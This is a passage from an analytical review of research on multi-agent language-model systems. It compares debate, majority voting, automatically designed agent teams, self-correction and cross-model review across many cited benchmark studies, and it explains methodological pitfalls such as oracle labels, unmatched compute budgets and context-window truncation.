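Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design their own teams of agents. Some choose the agents separately for each question. Others search for a good workflow beforehand or train a controller that assigns work to agents. The systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control sampled five answers from the same model and took a vote.

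With GPT-5, none of the six systems beat voting on GPQA-Diamond, BrowseComp-Plus or SWE-Bench Lite. The paper's abstract puts their cost at up to ten times that of voting, but its full results include higher ratios. On BrowseComp-Plus, the MAS-Zero system cost $1,370 and scored 71.6%, while voting cost $67 and scored 83.9%.

The exception was hard mathematics. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with voting and 38.2% with MAS-Zero, which cost 11 times as much as voting. MAS-Orchestra reached 37.6% and cost 27% more than voting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.2% with voting and 34.5% with MaAS, at almost the same cost. The Gemini result comes from one run, but the difference is 14 questions out of 168, and a larger budget can't explain it.

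Another exception was on GPQA-Diamond, where a system called DyLAN beat voting by about four points with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, and cost less in both cases. The published comparison also slightly favours voting, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report voting's best score across several runs, which will tend to be a lucky one. Most of the evidence suggests that these systems underperform voting, but the paper's headline conclusion that they do so consistently is too strong.

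They also found that DyLAN's agents, running on GPT-5, all agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions, so they had no disagreements to discuss. Replacing DyLAN's specialist roles with generic assistants changed accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. Another system, AFlow, uses a lot of computation to search for workflows, but seven of the 14 it produced ran one prompt three times and combined the results, which is in effect self-consistency.

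The one system that beat voting by a wide margin was built by hand. In the financial puzzles, a model gets long tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and must work out which investor could first or last have reached a profit target. Jwalapuram and colleagues had one agent identify the investors and targets, a second find the relevant trades and prices, and a third do the arithmetic. Python code ran these steps separately for each investor, then compared the results. GPT-5 scored 96.5%, up from 57.0% with voting, and the cost rose only from $478 to $555. GPT-OSS-120B went from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost of voting. GPT-4o barely improved, probably because it made too many mistakes even on the short steps.

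This is strong evidence that dividing up the work can help, but it is not evidence that adding a second model helps, because every agent ran on the same model. The experiment also did not include a single agent that handles one investor at a time, clears its context between investors and uses the same Python code. Such an agent might do just as well.

### Budgets and tasks where teams win

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools and many steps. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The best average result for a team was on financial analysis, where agents working under a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The worst was on PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft, where independent agents scored 17.0% and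 a single agent scored 56.8%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Their records of individual runs suggest why. On the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effects on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and pressing craft. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. It used its budget on messages about steps that were hardly necessary.

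It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens. But the teams averaged between 11.4 and 44.3 turns while the single agent averaged 7.2, and the paper equates this with 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so part of the financial gain may come from extra computation. The study also has no self-consistency control. Its independent agents come closest to one, but the system joins their outputs without a vote, which may be one reason they did so badly.

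Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This rule predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but the test is still necessary.

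Wunderlich and colleagues did include self-consistency, and teams scored higher. Their best method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model write answers, more copies read all of those answers and write improved ones, and a final copy combines the results. Self-consistency peaked at 68.7%, debate at 70.0% and mixture-of-agents at 71.4%, with roughly similar estimated computing times. They recommend self-consistency when the available computation is at most three times what a single answer takes.

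The margins are small. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, although the comparisons are somewhat more precise because every method answered the same questions. Each score is also the best of several configurations, and the teams had more settings to vary, which gave them more chances of a lucky high score. But mixture-of-agents also beat voting in many neighbouring configurations. A modest advantage for this model seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

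### Why the results differ

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) argue that these studies disagree largely because they hold different things fixed. Their model distinguishes dividing up a task from attempting it repeatedly.

When a single agent works through a long task, its context grows and it makes more mistakes at each step. Starting a fresh agent clears the context, but the new agent depends on a summary that may leave something out. Splitting the task pays when the errors avoided outnumber those that the handoffs introduce. If errors grow in a straight line with context length, and a fresh agent takes over after every step, splitting wins on tasks longer than

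2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*) steps,

where *h* is the cost of a handoff, λ the rise in errors per token of context, *s* the length of the summary and *k* the number of tokens that each step adds. (Errors here are the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare.) In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger of transactions. With *h* = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, *s* = 300 and *k* = 400, the formula gives 21.5, so a single agent is better for up to 21 transactions and a chain of agents for 22 or more. If λ is zero, so that context length has no effect, splitting never wins. That is essentially Tran and Kiela's assumption of perfect use of context.

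Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on real ledger tasks with the open model gpt-oss-20b. They measured how its errors grew with context and how much handoffs reduced reliability, and predicted that splitting would start to do better at about ten transactions. It did better at 20, 50 and 100, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They didn't test ledgers with fewer than 20 transactions, so the results confirm that splitting does better on long ledgers but don't show where that advantage begins.

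Tran and Kiela found hints of the same effect when they deliberately damaged the context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single Qwen3 agent beat a sequential team 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team was ahead. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce a clear reversal, so a team's advantage may depend on how misleading the damaged text is as well as how much of it there is.

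Voting over repeated attempts removes errors that vary between samples but leaves those that the samples share. Longer reasoning also stops helping eventually, though for different reasons. With enough computation, the better choice is the one that leaves fewer errors. Suppose a model fails on 5.5% of steps, and in 12% of cases all its samples succeed or fail together. Voting could then reduce failures to about 0.7% (0.12 × 5.5%) but no further. If longer reasoning leaves 2% of steps wrong, voting is better.

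These two trade-offs explain most of the disagreement. Multi-hop questions are short, so Tran and Kiela's single agents had little context to lose track of. The financial puzzles and financial analysis tasks contain a lot of material that divides neatly between agents, while PlanCraft is a short chain of steps that each depend on the last. Wunderlich and colleagues used a model without built-in reasoning, so it had no good way to use a large computation budget to think for longer. Asking it to refine its own answer made it less accurate than answering once. A reasoning model with the same budget might have matched mixture-of-agents, but they did not test one.

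The main comparisons in all four studies use copies of one model, so they measure the effect of teamwork and provide little evidence about adding a different model. The few mixed teams they include give no strong reason to expect a benefit. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Those that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. Wunderlich and colleagues found that three large Llama models and two small ones in four layers scored 67.5%, while three large ones in two layers scored 70.1% with less computation. The small models came from the same family as the large ones and were much weaker, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing equally strong models from different developers.

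## Separating the effect of debate from the effect of voting

A multi-agent debate does more than let models discuss a question. It also collects several independent answers, gives each model another attempt, and usually ends with a vote. Each of these could raise accuracy even if the models never read one another's messages, so a debate that beats a single answer may owe nothing to the discussion. (Safety researchers also use debate to help a person or a weaker model judge a claim, which is a different task from answering questions accurately.)

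*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later studies follow. It usually runs on copies of one model, called agents.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it independently.
2. The software shows each agent the other agents' full answers and asks it to answer again, using them as additional information.
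3. The software repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most frequent answer in the last round becomes the final answer.

Three agents write nine answers over an initial round and two rounds of discussion, but the final vote counts only the last three. The usual prompt doesn't tell the agents to attack one another's reasoning, so the name "debate" overstates how adversarial the process is.

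On 100 GSM8K problems, Du and colleagues found that a single agent scored 77%, a vote among three answers 81%, and debate 85%. Debate beat voting by only four problems, and it used three times as many answers. They also had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard, but on only 20 problems, far too few to measure the effect of mixing models.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They also compared the debate with a vote that used the same number of answers.

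| Answers generated | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (no vote) | not applicable |
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round of discussion) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate with nine answers scores half a point higher than the three-answer vote but 5.2 points lower than the nine-answer vote. The second gap is about 69 questions, far too many to be due to chance. The agents write their first three answers independently, so the debate would have scored roughly 82.5%, the same as the three-answer vote, if it had stopped before any discussion. Using six more answers for discussion added half a point, while using them as extra votes added 5.7 points.

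### Controls for each part of a debate

Four comparisons separate the possible sources of a gain.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers, against the average single answer | The effect of voting |
| Vote after each round, against the vote on the first answers | The combined effect of discussion and further attempts |
| Debate, against asking each agent to revise without any messages from others | The effect of reading other agents' answers |
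| Debate, against a vote over equally many independent answers | Whether discussion uses the computation better than voting |

The first two need no new model calls because the debate records already contain every answer. For the third, each agent sees its previous answer and the same request to revise it, but nothing from its peers. The fourth is the budget-matched control that Huang and colleagues added.

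It also helps to count how individual answers change. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a step makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Even if both rates are high, a debate can leave the total score unchanged. It is also useful to score separately the questions on which the agents disagree at first, since discussion has little to change on the others. If the agents agree at first on nearly all questions, as DyLAN's GPT-5 agents did, even a large effect on the remaining questions would barely change the total score.

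*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports the first two comparisons, using five agents on seven benchmarks that range from simple arithmetic to medical exam questions. The table gives average scores.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote before discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
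| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Both models did best with a vote before any discussion, which needs only a third as many answers as even a two-round debate. Choi and colleagues also tested a design in which each agent saw only some of its peers' answers, and one in which a central agent combined the answers. On average, both designs scored lower than the vote.

For Qwen, however, nearly all of the gap comes from the sums. The vote before discussion got 99% of them right, and two rounds of discussion cut that to 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%. Without the sums, Llama's vote is still 2.5 points ahead of debate. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored almost the same with voting and with debate on the two benchmarks Choi and colleagues tested it on. Their results are good evidence that discussion added little, but weaker evidence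 that it usually does harm.

### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each agent holds some points for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its points. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose three agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for the only wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Each agent then reads all three answers and, for each one, adds one point to the matching option.

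| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Points for right and wrong afterwards | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 60%. Discussion helps when most of the first answers are right and hurts when most are wrong, and the two effects cancel out.

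This holds whatever points an agent starts with. If an agent has *a* points for the right answer out of *n*, and reads *m* answers that are each right with probability *a*/*n*, its expected final count is *a* + *ma*/*n* points for the right answer out of *n* + *m*. That fraction simplifies to *a*/*n*, the chance it started with. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

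Discussion slightly lowers the accuracy of the three agents' majority vote, from 64.8% to 64.2%, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of five independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time, with one answer fewer than the debate used. In this model, extra attempts don't improve the vote if agents read each other's answers first, which fits what Huang and colleagues found on GSM8K.

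The proof assumes that agents only count answers. If they can recognise a better argument, a right answer should carry more weight than a wrong one. Suppose that in the example each right answer gets two points and each wrong answer gets one. After a single round, the average chance of being right rises from 60% to 66.3%. If wrong answers are more persuasive and get the two points instead, it falls to 53.5%. Whether debate helps therefore depends on how well the particular models judge arguments, which can't be determined from the proof.

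The theoretical model also assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. In a team of weak and strong models, reading each other's answers should on average help the weak ones and hurt the strong ones, though Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the group's combined belief still stays constant on average. The theoretical model also assumes that agents gain nothing from reconsidering the question on their own, although real AI models often do better or worse on a second attempt.

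Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But the average could also stay flat if agents recognised good arguments about as often as they fell for bad ones. The theory also doesn't easily explain Qwen's results on the sums, where the vote was 67% accurate after five rounds, well below a single agent's average of 81.4%.

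A rise in the agents' average accuracy would not prove that they judge arguments well either. In the example, agents that always copied the majority would raise their average accuracy from 60% to 64.8% without reading any of the reasoning. It would be more convincing if correct minorities persuaded incorrect majorities more often than incorrect minorities persuaded correct majorities.

### A matched comparison with 23 models

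Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with more than 5,500 debates and controls. They used 23 open models from 11 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion weights, which is small to mid-sized by current standards. In the standard debate, three agents answered independently and then revised their answers twice. In the control, the same model answered nine times independently, and a vote decided the final answer. Each score in the table is an average across all 23 models on 100 questions.

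| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate raised accuracy by four points and voting raised it by 4.4, so reporting the debate gain without the last column would be accurate but misleading. CommonsenseQA is the only task where the difference between debate and voting is too large to be easily explained by chance, and voting did better on it.

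Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens. But the debating agents read one another's answers in every round, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. It would usually cost less than 3.4 times as much, because nearly all the extra tokens are input, which is usually cheaper than output.

Both gains over one agent probably overstate the improvement in reasoning somewhat. Llama-3.2-3B alone got only 17% of the MMLU questions right, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. It most likely gave many answers in a form that the grading program couldn't read. More attempts give a model more chances to produce a readable answer, which would help explain why it scored 49% with debate and 45% with voting.

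To see when the gain appears, Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in ten teams of different models. The vote averaged 84.6% before discussion and 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through three more exchanges. This looks better for debate than the results of Choi and colleagues, but the first exchange also doubles the number of answers from three to six, and the extra votes alone might have added as much.

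Individual agents did improve during debate. They changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of all cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Debate also overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities in teams that used a single model, and 63.7% in mixed teams. Agents that merely copied the majority could not have done that, so the exact balance in the martingale proof doesn't hold for these models. To tell how well the agents judge arguments, we would also need the share of right majorities that debate overturned. The improvement from debate was still no larger than the improvement from adding more independent votes.

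Ferreira and colleagues also tested open-ended writing, using biographies of 40 computer scientists. Language models judged each claim against a reference article. Of the claims they could check, the article supported 55.6% after debate and 64.6% when agents wrote independently. But the figure for independent writing pools claims from nine biographies per person, and the figure for debate from only three, so some of the nine-point lead comes from the scoring method.

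Many debate systems give copies of one model different personalities to try to make their answers more varied. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, the average score fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Teams with nearly identical personas did worse than teams with very different ones, so the drop seems to come from playing a role at all, with variety offsetting a little of it. Choi and colleagues got slightly better results with relevant roles. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote by the same agents.

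### Text limits that changed the result

Debate and voting tied only after Ferreira and colleagues corrected an error. A model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Each round of debate adds the other agents' answers to that text, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. For five of the 23 models, the debate filled the window and left no room to reply, so the software returned empty answers, which the grading program marked wrong.

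In one extreme case, debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B ended with 93% to 100% of the final answers empty on three of the tasks. Debate initially scored 1.84 points lower than voting, but nearly all of that gap came from the software's context window setting. The gap shrank to 0.30 points when Ferreira and colleagues left out the affected results, and to 0.06 points when they reran them with a window of about 131,000 tokens.

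Another limit had the opposite effect on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. The software wrongly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Agents working alone often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debating agents could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. With this error, debate led voting by 3.2 points, although chance could have produced a lead of that size. With the intended limit, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

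Some published scores still look odd. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen3.5 models score between 8 and 11 points lower with nine votes than with one agent. Voting seldom lowers scores that much, so a length limit may still be cutting some answers short. If so, voting's true scores would be higher than the published ones. Anyone running such a test should report how many answers were empty or unreadable in each arm and each round. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether debate failed or the context window filled up.

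### Asking again without any discussion

None of the comparisons so far shows how much agents gain from a second attempt alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, May 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one model. All teams answered three times and then voted. Agents in the debate arm read their peers' answers before revising, while those in the isolated arm saw only their own previous answer. In a third arm, the prompt included reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether any effect came merely from the extra text. The tests used difficult MMLU subjects and GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones.

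| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

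In the first row, the extra attempts explain the whole gain from debate. At least one of Qwen's ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems in the first round, so a vote then could not have scored higher. Debate finished at 58.8%, but agents that made extra attempts without seeing one another's work reached 61.0%. Without this control, a tester would have credited discussion with a gain of at least 19 points. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of working, which probably left many easy mistakes to fix.

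Debate scored lower than the better of the two controls in all six rows, and the difference is statistically clear in the four that involve Qwen and Ministral. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as isolated revision. Qwen did surprisingly well with unrelated reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated solutions may have served as useful worked examples rather than meaningless noise.

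Debate also made agents agree more without making them more accurate. On the MMLU questions, 90.1% of Qwen's agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after isolated revision, yet the debating teams scored six points lower. A system that measures confidence by agreement would therefore assign higher confidence to answers after debate, even though more of them were wrong.

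The size of debate's disadvantage is much less certain than its direction. Each agent saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, which left little argument to judge. In an earlier run that limited answers on the MMLU questions to 350 tokens, Ministral scored 26.3 points lower with debate than with isolated revision, and most of its final answers were cut off. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap to 3.3 points. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised Qwen's temperature, debate came out slightly ahead on the same benchmark, 61.7% to 60.0%, a difference that chance could explain.

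The most damaging result for debate, Ministral's 20.7% on GSM-Hard, should be read with similar caution. After reading its peers' responses, the model abandoned 70% of its right answers and corrected only 10.7% of its wrong ones. Nothing similar happened with the same model on MMLU, or with the other two models on either benchmark. The result is therefore a poor guide to debate in general, but it is a reason to measure damage rates for each model and task.

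### Debates between different models

If copies of one model share the same blind spots, different models should have more to learn from one another. The best-known evidence for this comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They first tested five debate methods among copies of a single model, repeating the tests with four models on nine benchmarks. No method clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations.

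They then made one change to four of the methods, having the software randomly pick either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent had to answer. The table gives the average over all nine benchmarks for the original debate procedure and three later designs.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure of Du and colleagues | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
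| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

In three of the four methods, the mixture did better than either model debating with copies of itself. With the original method, it beat the better model by 2.4 points. The paper's headline gain for that method, 6.4%, is over the average of the two models, which is much easier to beat.

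Even 2.4 points may not be enough to justify the debate. A single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original debate procedure doesn't tell agents to reason step by step, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved mixed debates too. The mixture did better on AGIEval, a collection of questions from admission and qualification exams, where it scored 70.1%, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4o-mini debating with itself and 67.1% for GPT-4o-mini with voting. On that benchmark, the two models together probably achieved something that the stronger one could not achieve alone.

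Zhang and colleagues found that mixing two models in a debate helped mostly on questions that only one of the models could solve in its own debates. A vote by the same two models can also get some of those questions right, so it might have produced the same gain.

Ferreira and colleagues ran this missing control with their smaller models. They formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, and each member also answered three times independently, giving nine answers to vote on. Voting averaged 89.4% and debate 88.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, voting led by 0.93 points. Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 pairings of a team with a task, but the median difference was zero, so in many pairings the two methods tied.

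The loss was concentrated among teams with weaker members. In teams of three strong models, debate led by 0.44 points. It also led by 2.8 points on MMLU in one group of larger teams, which had four different models and a second copy of the weakest. Ferreira and colleagues made so many comparisons that one or two results like these could easily be luck. The result for strong teams still deserves a follow-up on harder tasks, because companies mostly combine strong models and these teams already got more than 93% of the answers right.

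Mixing models clearly helped some of the weaker teams. In 19 team-task pairings, debate beat the team's best member by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. This is evidence for using different models, though they didn't need to talk to one another to get the benefit. But the best member answered alone, and a vote among nine of its own answers might have closed part of the gap.

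Wunderlich and colleagues, by contrast, found a small lead for debate over self-consistency. Their model, Llama 3.1 70B, is larger than most of those Ferreira and colleagues used, and stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna tried Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, debate scored 58.6% and isolated revision 63.0%. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't rule out that those models gain more from discussion.

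### Designs that favour right answers

The martingale proof suggests that debate could be improved by making right answers harder to abandon than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tried this with an oracle label, which gave the software the correct answer. Once an agent answered correctly, the software kept that answer fixed for the rest of the debate. With Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, the average score rose from about 71% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting.

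Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires already knowing the right answer. The result is also hard to interpret as a measure of what discussion could achieve, because any process that makes repeated attempts and never loses a right answer will improve, even if the agents work alone. To measure what discussion adds, a tester would have to give agents that revise their answers alone the same protection against losing right answers.

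Choi and colleagues also designed two versions of debate that don't need the correct answer. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both averaged 76.3%, three points above ordinary debate but 0.6 points below the vote before discussion. Most of the improvement came on the sums, where ordinary debate had lowered accuracy so much. Both versions make debate behave more like a vote, so it isn't surprising that their results are close to the vote's.

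To do better than the vote, agents need other information about which answers are right. When the answers are programs, agents can get this information by running them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, AgentVerse with GPT-4o-mini solved 85.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while a single step-by-step answer solved 78.1%. AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the results to its agents. The other debate methods don't, and none of them scored above 74% with the same model. A single model that could run its own programs and read the results would be the right control, and it might do just as well.

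## Testing self-correction and review

The repair rate and the damage rate together determine how much a review changes a score, whether a model reviews its own work or another model's. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × repair rate − *a* × damage rate.

In the invented 500-question test, model A got 400 answers right alone and 424 with B as reviewer. Suppose A repaired 40 of its 100 wrong answers after the review and damaged 16 of its 400 right ones. The repair rate is then 40% and the damage rate 4%, and accuracy rises by 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 points. If 95% of A's first answers had been right, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by 1.8 points (0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 4). Repairs and damage cancel out when *a*, the share of first answers that are right, equals the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is about 91%.

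A review process can therefore help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones even if the reviewer is equally good at both. In practice, the rates at which the reviewer repairs and breaks drafts also change with the tasks, since the few errors left on an easy benchmark may be unusually hard to repair. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repaired and broke Claude's programs at rates that would increase the number of working programs only if fewer than about 71% of the drafts already worked, but 91% of them did.

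*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula and counts repairs and damage when open models revise their own answers. The table shows four of its results. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
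| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models have the same repair rate, and the larger one damages far fewer of its right answers. The larger model still loses accuracy because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to damage. The smaller model's very large gain is also suspicious because Llama 3.1 8B normally solves most GSM8K problems. Something other than its ability, such as the prompt or a length limit, probably made its first answers less accurate.

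### Three faults in early results

Weak first answers are one of three faults that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 when they re-examined methods with impressive self-correction results. The models they used are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but a test of two current models can easily have the same faults.

Some of the methods used oracle labels to decide when to stop. The software checked each answer against the answer key and prompted the model to revise only the wrong ones. Correct answers were never revised, so the damage rate was zero. With labels, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without them, the model had to decide whether to keep each answer, and its score fell to 74.7% after two rounds.

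On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after self-correction with labels and fell to 41.8% without them. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones, and stopping when the label showed a right answer, would have raised accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from the labels.

The same thing happens in a two-model test if the tester runs the reviewer only on tasks that the first model failed. This saves money, but it gives the reviewer no chance to turn right answers into wrong ones. In the invented example, the score would be 440 instead of 424. The same thing also happens if the tester keeps whichever version, draft or revision, passes the benchmark's hidden tests.

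Testing self-correction only on wrong answers doesn't measure how many right answers it would damage. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), models tried to correct only the solutions known to be wrong from a set of 500 mathematics problems. A Claude model repaired 43 of its 148 errors, and a DeepSeek model repaired five of its 30. If they had revised all 500 solutions at those repair rates, Claude would have lost accuracy overall by damaging more than 43 of its 352 right answers, and DeepSeek by damaging more than five of its 470.

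Another fault was comparing a method that makes several model calls with a baseline that makes only one. A round of self-correction usually takes three calls (answer, critique, revision), and two rounds take five. Huang and colleagues repeated the debate experiment and showed how much voting on the same number of answers can improve results. A two-model review also needs to be compared with a vote that uses the same number of calls.

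The remaining fault was a first prompt that left out part of the task. In Self-Refine, a 2023 experiment, a model had to write coherent text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that every word was required, while the feedback step had the model check for missing ones. Correction raised the share of words used from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all of the words in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% with a single call. Applying the original correction procedure to those drafts lowered the score to 75.1% and took seven calls.

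Testers can give the reviewer information that the first model lacked without noticing. They often write the reviewer's instructions after seeing what the first model got wrong, and so include requirements that the first model never received. If model B checks that a program works on an old version of Python, but model A was never told about that version, B will find real faults that one more sentence in A's prompt could have prevented. The same applies to documents, search tools and test results that only the reviewer can use.

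*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each has a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. At first, 29.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers passed. The table shows the pass rate for its fifth versions, grouped by what the revision prompts contained.

| Information in the revision prompts | Passed on the fifth version |
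|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 75.8% |
| The criteria that the last answer failed | 94.7% |

The last row is effectively a result with oracle labels. Lee and colleagues conclude from the middle row that the model can improve its answers but struggles to identify what needs fixing. That may be right, but they didn't test putting the checklist in the first prompt. A model given the criteria from the start might have done as well in one attempt.

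### What each design can test

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early literature and finds that many papers didn't make clear which question they addressed. It distinguishes three questions, each needing a different test.

| Question | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Can a model correct its answers unaided? | The same model and information at both steps, and a strong first prompt |
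| Can a model correct its answers with outside information? | First answers that already make as much use of that information as possible |
| Does the whole process beat other methods? | Strong alternatives that use comparable computation |

You can't answer any of these questions with a method that relies on oracle labels. You can use cross-model review to answer only the question in the last row, because if B improves A's work, that doesn't show that A can correct itself.

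Kamoi and colleagues treat web search and code execution differently. If only the reviewer can search the web, they consider the comparison with the first answer unfair, because the first model could have searched too. They accept tests in which only the revision step can run code, because in 2024 there was no easy way to use code execution to improve a first draft. That exception is out of date for coding agents, which routinely run code while writing it, so a fair test today would let the first model run code before submitting its work.

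They also recommend testing whether a reviewer can correct the work of a stronger model. If it can, that would be good evidence for using two models, because the gain couldn't come from the reviewer being more capable.

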